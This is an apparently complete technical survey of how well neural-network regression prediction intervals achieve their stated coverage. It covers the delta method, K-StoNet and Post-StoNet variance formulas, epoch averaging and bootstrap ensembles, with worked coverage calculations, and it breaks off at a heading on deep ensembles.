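# Prediction intervals for neural network regression: do they cover as often as they claim?

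## What a prediction interval claims and why it can miss

A prediction interval is a range, computed for one particular case, that should contain the outcome of that case with a stated probability. It accompanies a regression model, which predicts a number rather than a category. When the model is a straight line and the scatter around it follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, there is an exact formula for the interval. Neural networks, which are flexible functions with thousands or millions of adjustable weights, have no such formula, so researchers have devised several substitutes. Anyone can check a substitute by counting how often outcomes fall inside its intervals.

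*Single-slice ct body-weight prediction with image and metadata fusion* describes a network that estimates a patient's body weight from one CT slice and accompanying metadata. The researchers attached a 95% interval of plus or minus 9.87 kg to each prediction, so a patient predicted to weigh 80 kg gets an interval from 70.1 to 89.9 kg. These intervals contained the true weight in 93.8% of the test cases, close to the stated 95%. The researchers also tried setting the width from a different group of cases, most of which had been used to train the networks. A network's errors on its own training cases are unusually small, so these intervals were too narrow and contained the true weight only 75.5% of the time.

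### Where the error comes from

The usual model of the data is

y = f(x) + ε

where x is the input (here the scan), y is the outcome (the weight), f(x) is the mean outcome among all cases with that input, and ε is noise with mean zero. The noise is whatever makes two patients with identical inputs differ in weight. Its variance, σ², can change with x. More training cases do not reduce it, though a richer input, such as the patient's height, might.

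Training produces an estimate of f, written f̂. Now imagine training the same kind of network over and over, each time on a fresh data set of the same size and from fresh random starting weights, and let f̄(x) be the average prediction at x. The error on a new observation then splits exactly into three pieces:

y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f̂(x)]

The first piece is noise. The first bracket is bias, which is how much networks of this kind are wrong on average. The second bracket is the difference between this network and the average network, and its variance is the model variance, v. Since the noise in a new observation is independent of the training data, the expected squared error at x is σ² + bias² + v.

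Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, separate model variance into a part that comes from which data set was drawn and a part that comes from the training run, such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The part from the training run would remain even with unlimited data, but the part from the data set shrinks as data accumulate, so v tends to be small where training cases are dense and large where they are sparse.

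Researchers disagree about how much bias matters. *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (2018) treats the total variance as noise variance plus model variance, and treats networks with plenty of units as having low bias. Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, conceded that networks trained on limited data tend to flatten a sharp peak, but assumed that the resulting bias was negligible next to the variance, partly because anyone who could compute the bias would do better to correct the prediction. Jiménez and colleagues think ignoring bias is a serious mistake. They trained a group of networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly in one region, where the noise was close to zero. The networks all missed the oscillation in much the same way, so the estimate of model variance stayed low where the predictions were wrong, and part of the misfit was included in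 the noise estimate. That example is artificial, with a single input variable, but in general the spread among networks cannot reveal an error that they all share.

### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range for f(x), the mean outcome at x, while a prediction interval is a range for y, a single new outcome. For the CT network, the first is a range for the average weight of all patients with a given scan, and the second is a range for the weight of the patient being scanned. Only the prediction interval has to allow for ε, so it is wider. As the training data grows, the confidence interval shrinks towards zero width (bias and training-run effects aside), but a 95% prediction interval settles at about ±1.96σ for normal noise, since 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

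It is easy to compute a confidence interval and report it as a prediction interval. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, trained 40 networks for each task and took the middle 95% of their predictions as a 95% prediction interval. The spread of these estimates of f(x) reflects model variance but not noise, so the result is closer to a confidence interval. Unsurprisingly, these intervals were among those that covered less than 95% of outcomes in their tests.

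Confidence intervals are also much harder to check, because nobody observes f(x) in real data. Even when f is known, counting how often the intervals contain f(x) on one data set can mislead. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, give the example of a straight line through the origin, y = ax + ε. If a valid 95% confidence interval for the slope a contains the true slope, the corresponding range for f(x) is right at every x; otherwise it is wrong at every x. The count on any one data set is therefore 100% or 0%, never 95%.

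### Coverage and width

The nominal level of a prediction interval is the probability attached to it, written 1 − α, so α = 0.05 for a 95% interval. Its empirical coverage is the share of test outcomes that fell inside their intervals:

empirical coverage = (number of test cases with lower end ≤ y ≤ upper end) / (number of test cases)

Undercoverage means coverage below the nominal level. A modest shortfall on a small test set may be no more than chance.

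Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) point out in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* that a model that always returns the entire range of possible outcomes satisfies any coverage requirement but is useless. Reports of coverage should therefore include the average width of the intervals. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Brain Age Predictions via Conformal Prediction*, Samanta, Shafiei and colleagues (2026) built 90% intervals for the age of young people from their brain scans. Median coverage was 91%, but the intervals were 7.36 years wide and the participants were aged 6 to 22, so a typical interval spanned nearly half of the possible ages. In *Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning* (2026), the average interval for students' depression scores was 35.4 points wide on a 100-point scale. The researchers concluded from the width, more than from the coverage,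 that the model was no use for decisions about individuals.

Some researchers combine coverage and width in an interval score, where lower is better. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus, when the outcome falls outside the interval, twenty times (2/α) its distance from the nearest bound. *Fabric retrofit scenario analysis under uncertainty for an urban housing stock* (2026) gives an example, though with tree-based models rather than networks. For dwellings with one energy rating, a random forest had higher coverage than a rival model that covered 88.6%, but its intervals averaged 20.82 points wide against 17.45, and its interval score was worse, 30.18 against 26.50.

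### Coverage of what, on average over what?

"Contains the outcome 95% of the time" has at least three meanings, depending on what varies from one time to the next.

Average coverage lets the training set, the new input and the new outcome all vary. Training-conditional coverage fixes the training set, and with it the network and its intervals, and lets only the new case vary. Pointwise coverage is how often the interval contains the outcome for cases with exactly the input x. Papers use "conditional coverage" for both the training-conditional and the pointwise kind. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses it for the pointwise kind, whereas *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks* (Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb, 2020) uses it for coverage with the data set held fixed.

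Intervals can have the stated coverage on average but miss too often for some patients. Suppose that patients fall into two equal groups, and that 95% intervals contain the true weight for 100% of one group and 90% of the other. Average coverage is 95%, but a patient in the second group has a 10% chance of a miss, twice the stated rate. Unequal noise can cause this even when the network predicts the mean perfectly. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 3 kg in the first group and 6 kg in the second, an interval of ±9.87 kg for everybody covers 99.9% of the first group and 90.0% of the second.

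The two groups of patients could instead be two equally likely kinds of training set, one leading to intervals that cover 100% of new cases and the other to intervals that cover 90%. Average coverage is again 95%, but a hospital trains one network once, so its training-conditional coverage is either 100% or 90%. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) notes that a guarantee of average coverage limits only the mean miss rate across training sets. A 95% guarantee would hold even if one training set in twenty led to intervals that never contained the outcome, and the rest to intervals that always did.

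Patients would presumably want pointwise coverage. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges are right 95% of the time on average but never for patients under 25, which is possible if those patients make up 5% of the clinic and the ranges are always right for everyone else. When inputs are continuous, no method can guarantee pointwise coverage for every possible distribution of the data unless its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input. The reason is that a finite data set can't rule out that outcomes behave differently at exactly the x in question. Guarantees at each input therefore require assumptions, such as outcomes changing smoothly with x. Conformal prediction, which sets the width from errors on held-out data, avoids such assumptions by guaranteeing only average coverage.

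Average and local coverage can differ in real forecasts. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), a neural network's 95% intervals for national fertility rates had close to 95% coverage on average across populations. They contained every observation in 57% of the populations, but fewer than 80% of the observations in 6% of them. Some of that spread is chance, since each population has a limited number of observations, but the average was still a poor guide to coverage in those 6%.

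### What it costs to ignore model variance

The most common 95% prediction interval is f̂(x) ± 1.96σ, which would be correct if f̂ were equal to f. *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2026) describes the standard interval as treating the estimation error as zero and typically undercovering as a result.

The size of the loss follows from a short calculation. Give the recipe every advantage: no bias, normal errors, and a noise variance σ² that the analyst knows exactly. The error y − f̂(x) is then normal with mean zero and variance σ² + v, and the interval contains y whenever the error is no larger than 1.96σ in either direction. Dividing by the error's true standard deviation, √(σ² + v), gives

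coverage = 2Φ(1.96 / √(1 + v/σ²)) − 1

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Multiplying the width by √(1 + v/σ²) restores 95%.

| Model variance v | Coverage of the "95%" interval | Extra width needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.0% | none |
| 0.1σ² | 93.8% | 5% |
| 0.2σ² | 92.6% | 10% |
| 0.5σ² | 89.0% | 22% |
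| σ² | 83.4% | 41% |

Over this range, each additional tenth of σ² lowers coverage by about 1.2 percentage points. The loss is small when data are plentiful but serious when they are scarce. This fits the remark in *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that an interval can be valid in the limit of unlimited data and still undercover in small samples.

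Bias lowers coverage further. If v is 0.2σ² and the network's predictions are half a noise standard deviation too low on average, coverage falls from 92.6% to 89.6%. Widening the interval to allow for v raises coverage only to 92.6%, because the interval is still centered too low.

Simulations also show a shortfall in coverage, and they suggest that the calculation doesn't fully explain it. Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, generated data with normal noise of variance 1, trained networks on 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and built 95% intervals from an estimated mean and an estimated variance, with no allowance for model variance. Average coverage over 500 repetitions was between 88.7% and 91.9%, and the larger training set improved it only slightly. Wu and Politis attribute the shortfall to the missing model variance.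 But their intervals were already wider on average than the ideal interval for this problem, at just under 4 to 4.27 compared with 3.92.

Errors in f̂ must account for part of the undercoverage, since an interval of the right width covers too rarely if it is centered in the wrong place. Uneven widths probably account for more. The variance estimate was the difference between two network outputs, one of them squared, and it came out negative at some test points. No interval existed there, so Wu and Politis had to leave those points out. Intervals that are too wide at some inputs do not fully make up for those that are too narrow at others. If half were ±1.46σ and half ±2.46σ, the average would be ±1.96σ, but coverage would be 92.1% even with a perfect f̂.

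There are four main ways to try to do better. A network can estimate the noise variance, and a formula turns that estimate into an interval, which some versions average over the last epochs (passes through the training data). Resampling methods retrain the network many times to measure v directly. Other methods skip variances and train a network to output the two ends of the interval. Held-out calibration sets the width from errors on cases kept out of training. The choice among them depends on which parts of the error the width includes, how many networks someone has to train, and whether any of the three kinds of coverage has been proved.

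## Intervals from one network's variance formula, averaged over training epochs

Statistical theory provides a formula for the missing model variance, which is how much a network's prediction at x would vary with different training sets. The analyst applies the formula to a single trained network and adds the result to an estimate of the noise variance. This takes little compute because the network is trained only once. Because the two variances are estimated separately, a user can also tell whether more data would narrow a wide interval. The width can differ from one input to the next, unlike the body-weight network's interval, which is ±9.87 kg for every patient.

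### The delta method

For a straight-line fit the formula is exact. Hwang and Ding in 1997 and De Veaux and colleagues in 1998 carried it over to neural networks with the delta method, which treats a curved function as straight over short distances. Suppose that the network has p weights, that some set of weights θ* reproduces f exactly, and that training on n cases finds the weights θ̂ with the smallest squared error. If θ̂ is close to θ*, then

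f̂(x) − f(x) ≈ g(x)ᵀ(θ̂ − θ*)

where g(x) is the gradient, a list of p numbers giving the rate at which the prediction at x changes as each weight changes. The error in the prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the errors in the weights.

Those errors come from the noise in the training outcomes. Let J be the Jacobian matrix, which has a row for each training case and a column for each weight, and whose rows are the gradients at the training inputs. As in linear regression, the variances and covariances of the weight errors are approximately σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹, so the model variance at x is

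v(x) ≈ σ² g(x)ᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g(x)

It is large where the prediction depends heavily on weights that the training data determine poorly. Adding the noise of a new observation gives the prediction interval

f̂(x) ± t · s · √(1 + g(x)ᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g(x))

The estimate s² of σ² is the sum of the squared training residuals (outcome minus prediction) divided by n − p. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is close to 1.96 when n − p is large. Dropping the 1 under the root gives a confidence interval.

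Rivals and Personnaz (2000), in *Construction of confidence intervals for neural networks based on least squares estimation*, derive the confidence interval version and offer it as an alternative that takes less computation than retraining the network many times. They show that the estimated model variance, averaged over the training inputs, is about s²p/n for p weights and n cases. With 13 weights and 200 cases, the model variance is about 0.065σ², which lowers the coverage of the plain ±1.96σ interval by less than one percentage point. With 7 weights and 30 cases, it is about 0.23σ², and coverage falls by nearly three points.

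When its assumptions hold, the approximation is good. Rivals and Personnaz generated 50 cases from a network with 7 weights and fitted a network of the same form. They simulated 10,000 more sets of outcomes, refitted the network to each, and measured how much the predictions varied. The formula, applied to a single data set, gave variances close to the measured ones across the whole input range.

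### Why the formula fails for large networks

The formula requires inverting JᵀJ, which is possible only if the effect of each weight can be told apart from the effects of the others. This is impossible when there are more weights than training cases, and most modern networks have far more weights than cases. JᵀJ can also be impossible to invert in small networks.

Weihs and Jastrow (2020), in *Class Prediction by Prediction Intervals for Neural Nets*, restate Hwang and Ding's result that a neural network's weights are never identifiable, meaning that several sets of weights always give the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units (the network's intermediate calculations) leaves every prediction unchanged. Such swaps are harmless because the alternative sets of weights are isolated points, and the formula works near any one of them. Redundant units do cause a problem. If a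 hidden unit has no influence on the output, or if two units compute the same thing, some weights can vary continuously without changing any prediction. The data then cannot determine those weights, and JᵀJ has no inverse.

Rivals and Personnaz measured how soon this happens by fitting networks of increasing size to a curve with one input and computing the condition number of each Jacobian J, which grows without limit as JᵀJ gets closer to having no inverse. They rejected any network with a condition number much larger than 10⁸, because forming JᵀJ squares it and ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits. With 200 cases, networks with up to six hidden units, or 19 weights, were acceptable, and the seven-unit network had a condition number of 10¹¹. With 30 cases, the limit was four hidden units, and the five-unit network, which has 16 weights, reached 10¹⁵.

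Software can still compute an interval when the matrix inverse in the formula does not exist. Weihs and Jastrow substitute a pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that always exists. When the Jacobian is singular, an R function described on RDocumentation, which cites De Veaux and colleagues, uses weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, with its parameter set to 0.5 by default. The width of the interval then depends partly on which fix the analyst chose.

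People also don't usually train large networks to the least-squares minimum that the formula assumes. They stop early or use weight decay, and Rivals and Personnaz point out that both bias the estimate of f. Small data sets cause bias too. With 30 cases, Rivals and Personnaz's selection procedure picked a network with two hidden units, which could not follow the curve. In the half of the input range where the network fit poorly, its output hardly depended on most of the weights, so the estimated variance was low and constant, and the intervals were narrow even though the predictions were wrong.

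### K-StoNet: turning the network into a chain of regressions

Sun and Liang (2022), in *A Kernel-Expanded Stochastic Neural Network*, keep the idea of a variance formula but redesign the network so that each step of the calculation is a small, well-behaved regression. They call the design K-StoNet. With h hidden layers it is

Y₁ = b₁ + βφ(x) + e₁
Yᵢ = bᵢ + wᵢψ(Yᵢ₋₁) + eᵢ, for i = 2, …, h
y = bₕ₊₁ + wₕ₊₁ψ(Yₕ) + eₕ₊₁

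where the b's and w's are weights and ψ is the activation function, which bends the output of each layer. An ordinary network has the same structure, apart from two changes.

The first hidden layer is a kernel method, represented by βφ(x). Each of its units is a support vector regression, which ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance. A unit's prediction for a new case is a weighted sum of that case's similarities to the training cases, where the similarity of x and x′ is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). The layer is there mainly to avoid poor solutions. Under Sun and Liang's conditions, when a network begins with such a layer, every point where training could settle is a global optimum. The layer is also flexible enough that five hidden units sufficed in most of their experiments.

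The other change is noise at the hidden layers. The last error, eₕ₊₁, is the ordinary noise in the outcome, but e₁ to eₕ are artificial. They turn the hidden values Y₁ to Yₕ into random quantities that nobody observes, so that training becomes a problem of missing data. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Imputation. For each training case, draw hidden values that are plausible given the input, the outcome and the current weights. Sun and Liang do this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method of random sampling that follows gradients, usually for 25 steps.
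2. Regression. Treat the drawn values as data and refit each layer separately. The first layer is a set of support vector regressions, and the later layers are linear regressions.

Each regression has a single optimum. A round uses the whole training set, so it counts as one epoch. Tens of epochs are usually enough. The first layer takes most of the time, and that time grows with the cube of the number of cases. For 10,000 cases with 54 inputs, an epoch took just under half a minute.

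This arrangement avoids the delta method's huge matrix. With five hidden units, the output layer is a regression with six coefficients. Sun and Liang ask for hidden layers that are narrow compared with √n (about 22 for 500 training cases), so that standard regression theory applies to each layer.

### The variance, layer by layer

The interval for a new case starts from the uncertainty in the first hidden layer and carries it forward, using the law of total variance:

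Var(Zᵢ) = E[Var(Zᵢ | Zᵢ₋₁)] + Var(E[Zᵢ | Zᵢ₋₁])

where Zᵢ is the value at layer i for the new case. The total variance is the mean of the conditional variances plus the variance of the conditional means. Here the mean of the conditional variances is the uncertainty that layer i adds because its own coefficients are estimates. The variance of the conditional means is the uncertainty it inherits from the layer before.

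For the first layer, Sun and Liang borrow a variance formula from a Bayesian interpretation of support vector regression. Its value is smaller when the new case is similar to certain of the training cases. For later layers, the calculation is easiest to see with one hidden unit and no constant term:

Σᵢ ≈ ς²(ψ² + V)/A + w²V, with V = (ψ′)²Σᵢ₋₁

Here Σᵢ₋₁ is the variance from the previous layer, ψ and ψ′ are the value and slope of the activation function at the new case, and w is the fitted weight. A is the sum of squared activations over the training cases, and ς² is the residual variance of that layer's regression. With several units, the same formula holds with matrices in place of numbers.

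Suppose the hidden unit for a new patient has value 0.5 with variance 0.04, and the activation function is tanh, whose slope at 0.5 is 0.786. Then V = 0.786² × 0.04, or about 0.025. If w = 2, the inherited variance is 4V, or about 0.099. If ς² = 1 and A = 100, the coefficient's own uncertainty adds only 0.002. The model variance at the output is therefore about 0.1.

The last step adds the mean squared training residual:

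total variance = (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f̂(xⱼ))² + Σₕ₊₁

and the 95% interval is f̂(x) ± 1.96 times the square root of this total. If the mean squared residual is 1, the total in the example is 1.1.

The residual term is the same for every input, so only the model variance makes some intervals wider than others. This weakens the claim that the method gives each input its own width. Where the noise varies between inputs, coverage will still be uneven, as it was for the two groups of patients.

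### Averaging over epochs

The algorithm draws new hidden values in every epoch, so the weights keep changing slightly even after training has settled. Each late epoch gives a slightly different network with its own interval. Epoch averaging computes the prediction and total variance for the new case at each of the last m epochs, and from them the two ends of the interval. It then averages the m lower ends and the m upper ends.

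Averaging the lower and upper ends separately gives an interval centered on the mean prediction, with the average width of a single network's interval. The mean prediction is steadier than any single prediction, but the interval doesn't narrow to match. An interval that was slightly too narrow for one network can therefore be closer to the right width for the average.

How much this helps depends on how alike the epochs are. Suppose that the noise variance is 1 and the model variance is 0.2, so the error in a new observation has variance 1.2, but the formula estimates the total as 1.1. Without bias, and with normal errors, a single epoch's interval covers

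2Φ(1.96 × √(1.1/1.2)) − 1 = 93.9%

If the errors of any two epochs' networks have correlation ρ, the average of m predictions has variance v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. With ρ = 0.8 and 25 epochs, this is 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2/25) = 0.162. The error variance falls from 1.2 to 1.162, and coverage rises to 94.4%. More epochs would barely raise coverage, since five already give 94.3%. Averaging does not remove errors that come from the training set, which all the epochs share.

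If the formula had given the correct total of 1.2, averaging would have raised coverage to 95.4%. So epoch averaging raises coverage slightly, which helps when the intervals are a little too narrow, but it does not correct the width. Sun and Liang justify it with a theorem that, as the data grow, the average of the weights over many epochs converges to the true weights, and the average of any sufficiently smooth function of the weights converges to that function's value at the true weights. But under the same theorem the weights at the last epoch also converge, so it gives no reason to expect averaging to improve coverage at any particular sample size.

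Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Checkpoint Ensembles*, average only a network's predictions, using the epochs that scored best on validation data (cases held out to monitor training). In classification tests, this was more accurate than the single best epoch by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on news articles and 1.9 to 2.3 on small images (95% confidence intervals). Averaging five networks trained from different starting weights gained more, 1.5 to 2.6 points on news articles and 3.7 to 4.8 on small images. Averaging predictions over epochs steadies the center of an interval but does not provide its width.

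The spread of predictions between epochs is too small to use as the model variance, because predictions from one run share most of their error. In the example, the expected spread is v(1 − ρ) = 0.04, a fifth of the true model variance. The table compares these uses, assuming for the last two rows that the noise variance of 1 is known.

| 95% interval in the example | Error variance | Variance used for the width | Coverage |
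| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last epoch only, variance formula | 1.200 | 1.10 | 93.9% |
| Ends averaged over 5 epochs | 1.168 | 1.10 | 94.3% |
| Ends averaged over 25 epochs | 1.162 | 1.10 | 94.4% |
| Predictions averaged over 25 epochs, noise only | 1.162 | 1.00 | 93.1% |
| Predictions averaged over 25 epochs, noise plus epoch spread | 1.162 | 1.04 | 93.6% |

The spread may still indicate where a network is less reliable. A method called UACQR uses the spread only as a scaling factor and uses held-out data to set the overall size of the intervals.

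### The K-StoNet test

Sun and Liang tested their intervals on simulated data. The outcome was

y = 5x₂/(1 + x₁²) + 5 sin(x₃x₄) + 2x₅ + ε

with normal noise of variance 1 and five correlated inputs. The network did not see the inputs themselves, but copies with random measurement error added. Sun and Liang drew 100 training sets of 500 cases and one test set of 500, and trained a K-StoNet with five hidden units for 50 epochs on each training set. For each test case they counted how many of the 100 intervals, with a nominal level of 95%, contained the outcome. They then averaged the 500 counts.

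Mean coverage was 93.812% with intervals from the last epoch and 94.026% with endpoints averaged over the last 25 epochs. The standard deviation was just under 0.8 points in both cases. This is good coverage for a method that trains one network. In the simulations by Wu and Politis, which differed in design, intervals that ignored model variance covered 89% to 92%. Averaging raised coverage by 0.2 points, the gain the worked example would give if the correlation between epochs were 0.9 instead of 0.8.

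The remaining shortfall of about one point could come from the residual term. Training residuals understate the noise, as the body-weight example showed. The delta method corrects for this by dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p, but Sun and Liang divide by n. In a linear regression, the mean squared residual then averages σ²(1 − p/n), and the estimated model variance adds σ²p/n, so the total is σ² when it should be about σ²(1 + p/n). With p/n = 0.1, a 95% interval would have 93.8% coverage. K-StoNet fell short by about that much, though it is not a linear regression. The measurement error is another possible cause, since it makes the noise larger at some inputs than at others.

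In another experiment in the 2022 paper, with data of the same design but somewhat different settings, a K-StoNet with five hidden units had a mean squared error of 6.7 on the training cases and 9.1 on the test cases. Both are far above 1 because of the measurement error. If the errors were normally distributed, intervals based on the training residual alone would cover about 91% of test cases. So the model variance from the recursion probably raised coverage in the coverage test.

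A larger K-StoNet, with three hidden layers of 20 units, had a training error of 4.7 and a test error of 10.1. Intervals based on the residual variance alone would cover about 82% of cases, and the recursion would have to supply more than half of the total variance to raise coverage to 95%. Sun and Liang did not test intervals from this network. Measuring residuals on cases outside the training set, as Heskes did with resampled networks, would remove the error that comes from using training residuals.

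### Post-StoNet: a small network on top of a large one

K-StoNet replaces the usual network, which is no help to someone who already has a large one. Sun and Liang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large-Scale Deep Networks via Post-StoNet Modeling*, leave the large network alone and model only its last step:

1. Run a validation set, which played no part in training the large network, through that network, and record the output of the last hidden layer for each case.
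2. Fit a small stochastic network from these outputs to the outcomes. It has noise at the hidden layer, as in K-StoNet, but no kernel layer. A lasso penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, sets most of the weights to zero.
3. Collect several late estimates of the small network's weights. For a new case, compute an interval from each with the layer-by-layer formula and average the ends.

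The method needs validation data because a large network may have memorised its training outcomes, which makes the relationship between its last layer and those outcomes look much stronger than it will be for new cases. Ignoring the large network's model variance is less of a problem than it seems, because after training the last-layer outputs are just a new set of inputs. If the large network is poor, those inputs predict the outcome badly and the estimated noise is large, so the intervals should be wide but still valid.

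Sun and Liang first tested the small-network part alone, on data from two simulated networks, one with one hidden layer and one with two. Only 5 of the 20 inputs mattered, the inputs were correlated, and the noise variance was 1. They again used 100 training sets of 500 cases and 500 test cases, with a nominal level of 95% and intervals from the last iteration only. With three sizes of artificial noise, mean coverage was 94.8%, 94.5% and 94.3% for the network with one hidden layer, and 94.6%, 94.4% and 94.3% for the network with two. The smallest artificial noise gave coverage closest to 95% for both networks. The standard deviations were a little over 2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for K-StoNet.

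They then used ten real data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 40% of each data set, used another 40% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%, repeating this with ten random splits. The nominal level was 90%. They compared the intervals with those from split conformal prediction, which here used roughly the 90th percentile of the same network's absolute errors on the validation set as the half-width for every case.

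| Data set | Cases | Post-StoNet coverage | Conformal coverage | Post-StoNet width | Conformal width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liver | 345 | 90.14% | 90.72% | 9.49 | 12.73 |
| QSAR | 908 | 89.01% | 88.74% | 3.13 | 3.54 |
| Community | 1,994 | 88.25% | 89.05% | 0.466 | 0.507 |
| STAR | 2,166 | 90.85% | 90.46% | 841 | 915 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 90.62% | 90.33% | 7.42 | 9.63 |
| Parkinson | 5,875 | 89.40% | 89.49% | 32.1 | 36.0 |
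| Power Plant | 9,568 | 90.97% | 89.99% | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| Bike | 10,886 | 89.84% | 89.75% | 174 | 182 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 89.41% | 90.04% | 13.1 | 14.4 |
| Year | 515,345 | 90.64% | 90.01% | 29.4 | 32.1 |

Both methods had an average coverage of 89.9% across the ten data sets, and the Post-StoNet intervals were 5% to 25% narrower on every one. But Post-StoNet also refits the prediction on the validation data, while the conformal intervals stay centered on the original network, which Sun and Liang describe as overfitted. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from the better predictions and not from the variance formula. Conformal intervals around the refitted network's predictions would show how much, but Sun and Liang did not try them. They did try conformal intervals around a refitted linear model, and these were often even wider, though the linear model fitted some data sets badly.

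The coverage near 90% is also partly due to tuning. For each data set, Sun and Liang chose the strength of the lasso penalty by cross-validation on the validation data, picking the value whose coverage was closest to 90%. Held-out outcomes therefore helped set the intervals, as in conformal prediction, but without conformal prediction's guarantee of average coverage.

When Sun and Liang removed the penalty on the Community data, coverage fell to 29.25%. The small network for this data has about 2,000 weights, and the validation set has about 800 cases, so without a penalty the network can fit those cases almost perfectly. That would make the residuals, and therefore the intervals, far too small.

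### What the theory assumes and proves

Sun and Liang present the collapse on the Community data as evidence that their theory needs consistent estimates, meaning estimates that approach the true weights as the amount of data grows. Their proof of consistency assumes that the true relation is a sparse network of the kind they fit, that its noise levels are known, and that the penalty has the right strength. The simulated data came from such networks, but for real data the assumption can only be approximately true.

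The artificial noise must be large enough to keep the hidden values from being redundant, since redundancy made JᵀJ impossible to invert in the delta method, and small enough for the stochastic network to behave like an ordinary one. For a network with 500 hidden units and 500 training cases, like the one in the simulation, the upper limit on the variance of the hidden noise is of the order of 1/500, or 0.002. The lower limit applies to the square of that variance. With an outcome noise variance of 1, the square must exceed a figure of the order of log(500)/500, or 0.012, so the variance itself must exceed about 0.11, far above the upper limit. The conditions concern rates of growth and leave constants free, so no single experiment can violate them. Given the gap between these limits, though, the theory seems to describe samples much larger than the 500 cases in the test.

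The guarantee for the intervals themselves, Corollary 3.11, has a problem of its own. In Sun and Liang's wording, the probability that the interval contains μ(z, θ*), the true mean outcome for a new case z, tends to 1 − α. The interval is

μ(z, θ̂) ± 1.96 √(Σ̂ + ς²)

at the 95% level, where Σ̂ is the model variance from the recursion and ς² is the mean squared training residual. As the data grow, μ(z, θ̂) approaches the true mean and Σ̂ shrinks to zero, but ς² approaches the noise variance. The interval ends up centered on the true mean with a half-width of about 1.96σ, so it contains the true mean with a probability that tends to 100%, not 95%. The noise term makes sense only if the target is a new observation, and for that target the limit is indeed 95%, provided that the noise is normal with constant variance.

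Sun and Liang presumably intended this. Their simulated coverages of 94% to 95% also fit it, because intervals that wide would contain the true mean nearly every time.

Read this way, the corollary is correct but weak. Because Σ̂ vanishes in the limit, the same guarantee holds for the plain interval f̂(x) ± 1.96σ with a consistent estimate of σ. The corollary therefore can't show that the recursion gives the right model variance at 500 cases, and the evidence for that comes from the simulations.

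## Intervals from resampled and retrained networks

If an analyst could draw 100 fresh training sets and train a network on each, the variance of the 100 predictions at x would directly estimate the model variance v(x). The estimate would not need gradients or a matrix inverse, and training would not have to reach a least-squares minimum. It would include the effects of early stopping, weight decay and random starting weights, because every network would be trained the same way as the one in use. Schupbach, Sheppard and Forrester, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Network Ensembles using U-Statistics*, note that Tibshirani compared several methods in 1996 and found that the bootstrap gave the most accurate standard errors for predictions.

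With only one data set, each method needs a substitute for new training sets. Some methods redraw cases from the data, some simulate new outcomes from a fitted network, and some keep the data unchanged and vary only the random start.

### Heskes's bootstrap

Heskes treats the available data as a stand-in for the population they came from:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, with as many cases as the original data set, at random and with replacement. Some cases appear several times, and a share of (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, do not appear at all.
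2. Train a network on the sample, and stop when its error on the left-out cases starts to rise.
3. Repeat with new samples. The average output is the prediction, and the spread of the outputs around it gives a confidence interval for f(x).

The left-out cases can also be used to estimate the noise variance. With 25 networks, about nine will have trained without any given case, so their errors on it are not biased downward as the body-weight network's training errors were. Heskes fits a separate model of the noise variance to these validation residuals. A validation residual contains model error as well as noise. If there is no bias, its expected square is σ² + v, where σ² is the noise variance and v is the model variance, so v must be subtracted to avoid counting it twice in the prediction interval. If the squared residuals near x average 1.2 and the networks' spread gives v = 0.2, the noise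 variance is 1.0. The 95% prediction interval is then ±1.96√1.2, or ±2.15.

On a synthetic example, Heskes found that these intervals extrapolated and interpolated better than existing methods where data were limited, and that their actual coverage was closer to the nominal level. One synthetic example is weak evidence, but the method addresses both main causes of undercoverage by including the model variance and by not estimating the noise from training errors.

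### Why the spread alone is too narrow

An ensemble's spread looks like a ready-made prediction interval, and Kompa and colleagues used it as one, but it leaves out the noise. With normal errors and no bias, an interval of ±1.96 ensemble standard deviations around one network's prediction has

coverage = 2Φ(1.96 √(v/(σ² + v))) − 1

| Model variance v | Coverage of ±1.96 ensemble standard deviations |
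| --- | --- |
| 0.01σ² | 15.5% |
| 0.1σ² | 44.5% |
| 0.2σ² | 57.6% |
| 0.5σ² | 74.2% |
| σ² | 83.4% |

With v = 0.2σ², the spread-only interval misses about four observations in ten. Centering it on the average of many networks would raise coverage to at most 62%. An interval that includes only the noise covers 92.6%. More data lowers the spread-only interval's coverage, because v shrinks and the noise does not. The usual remedy is to have each network estimate the noise as well.

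### Deep ensembles and dropout

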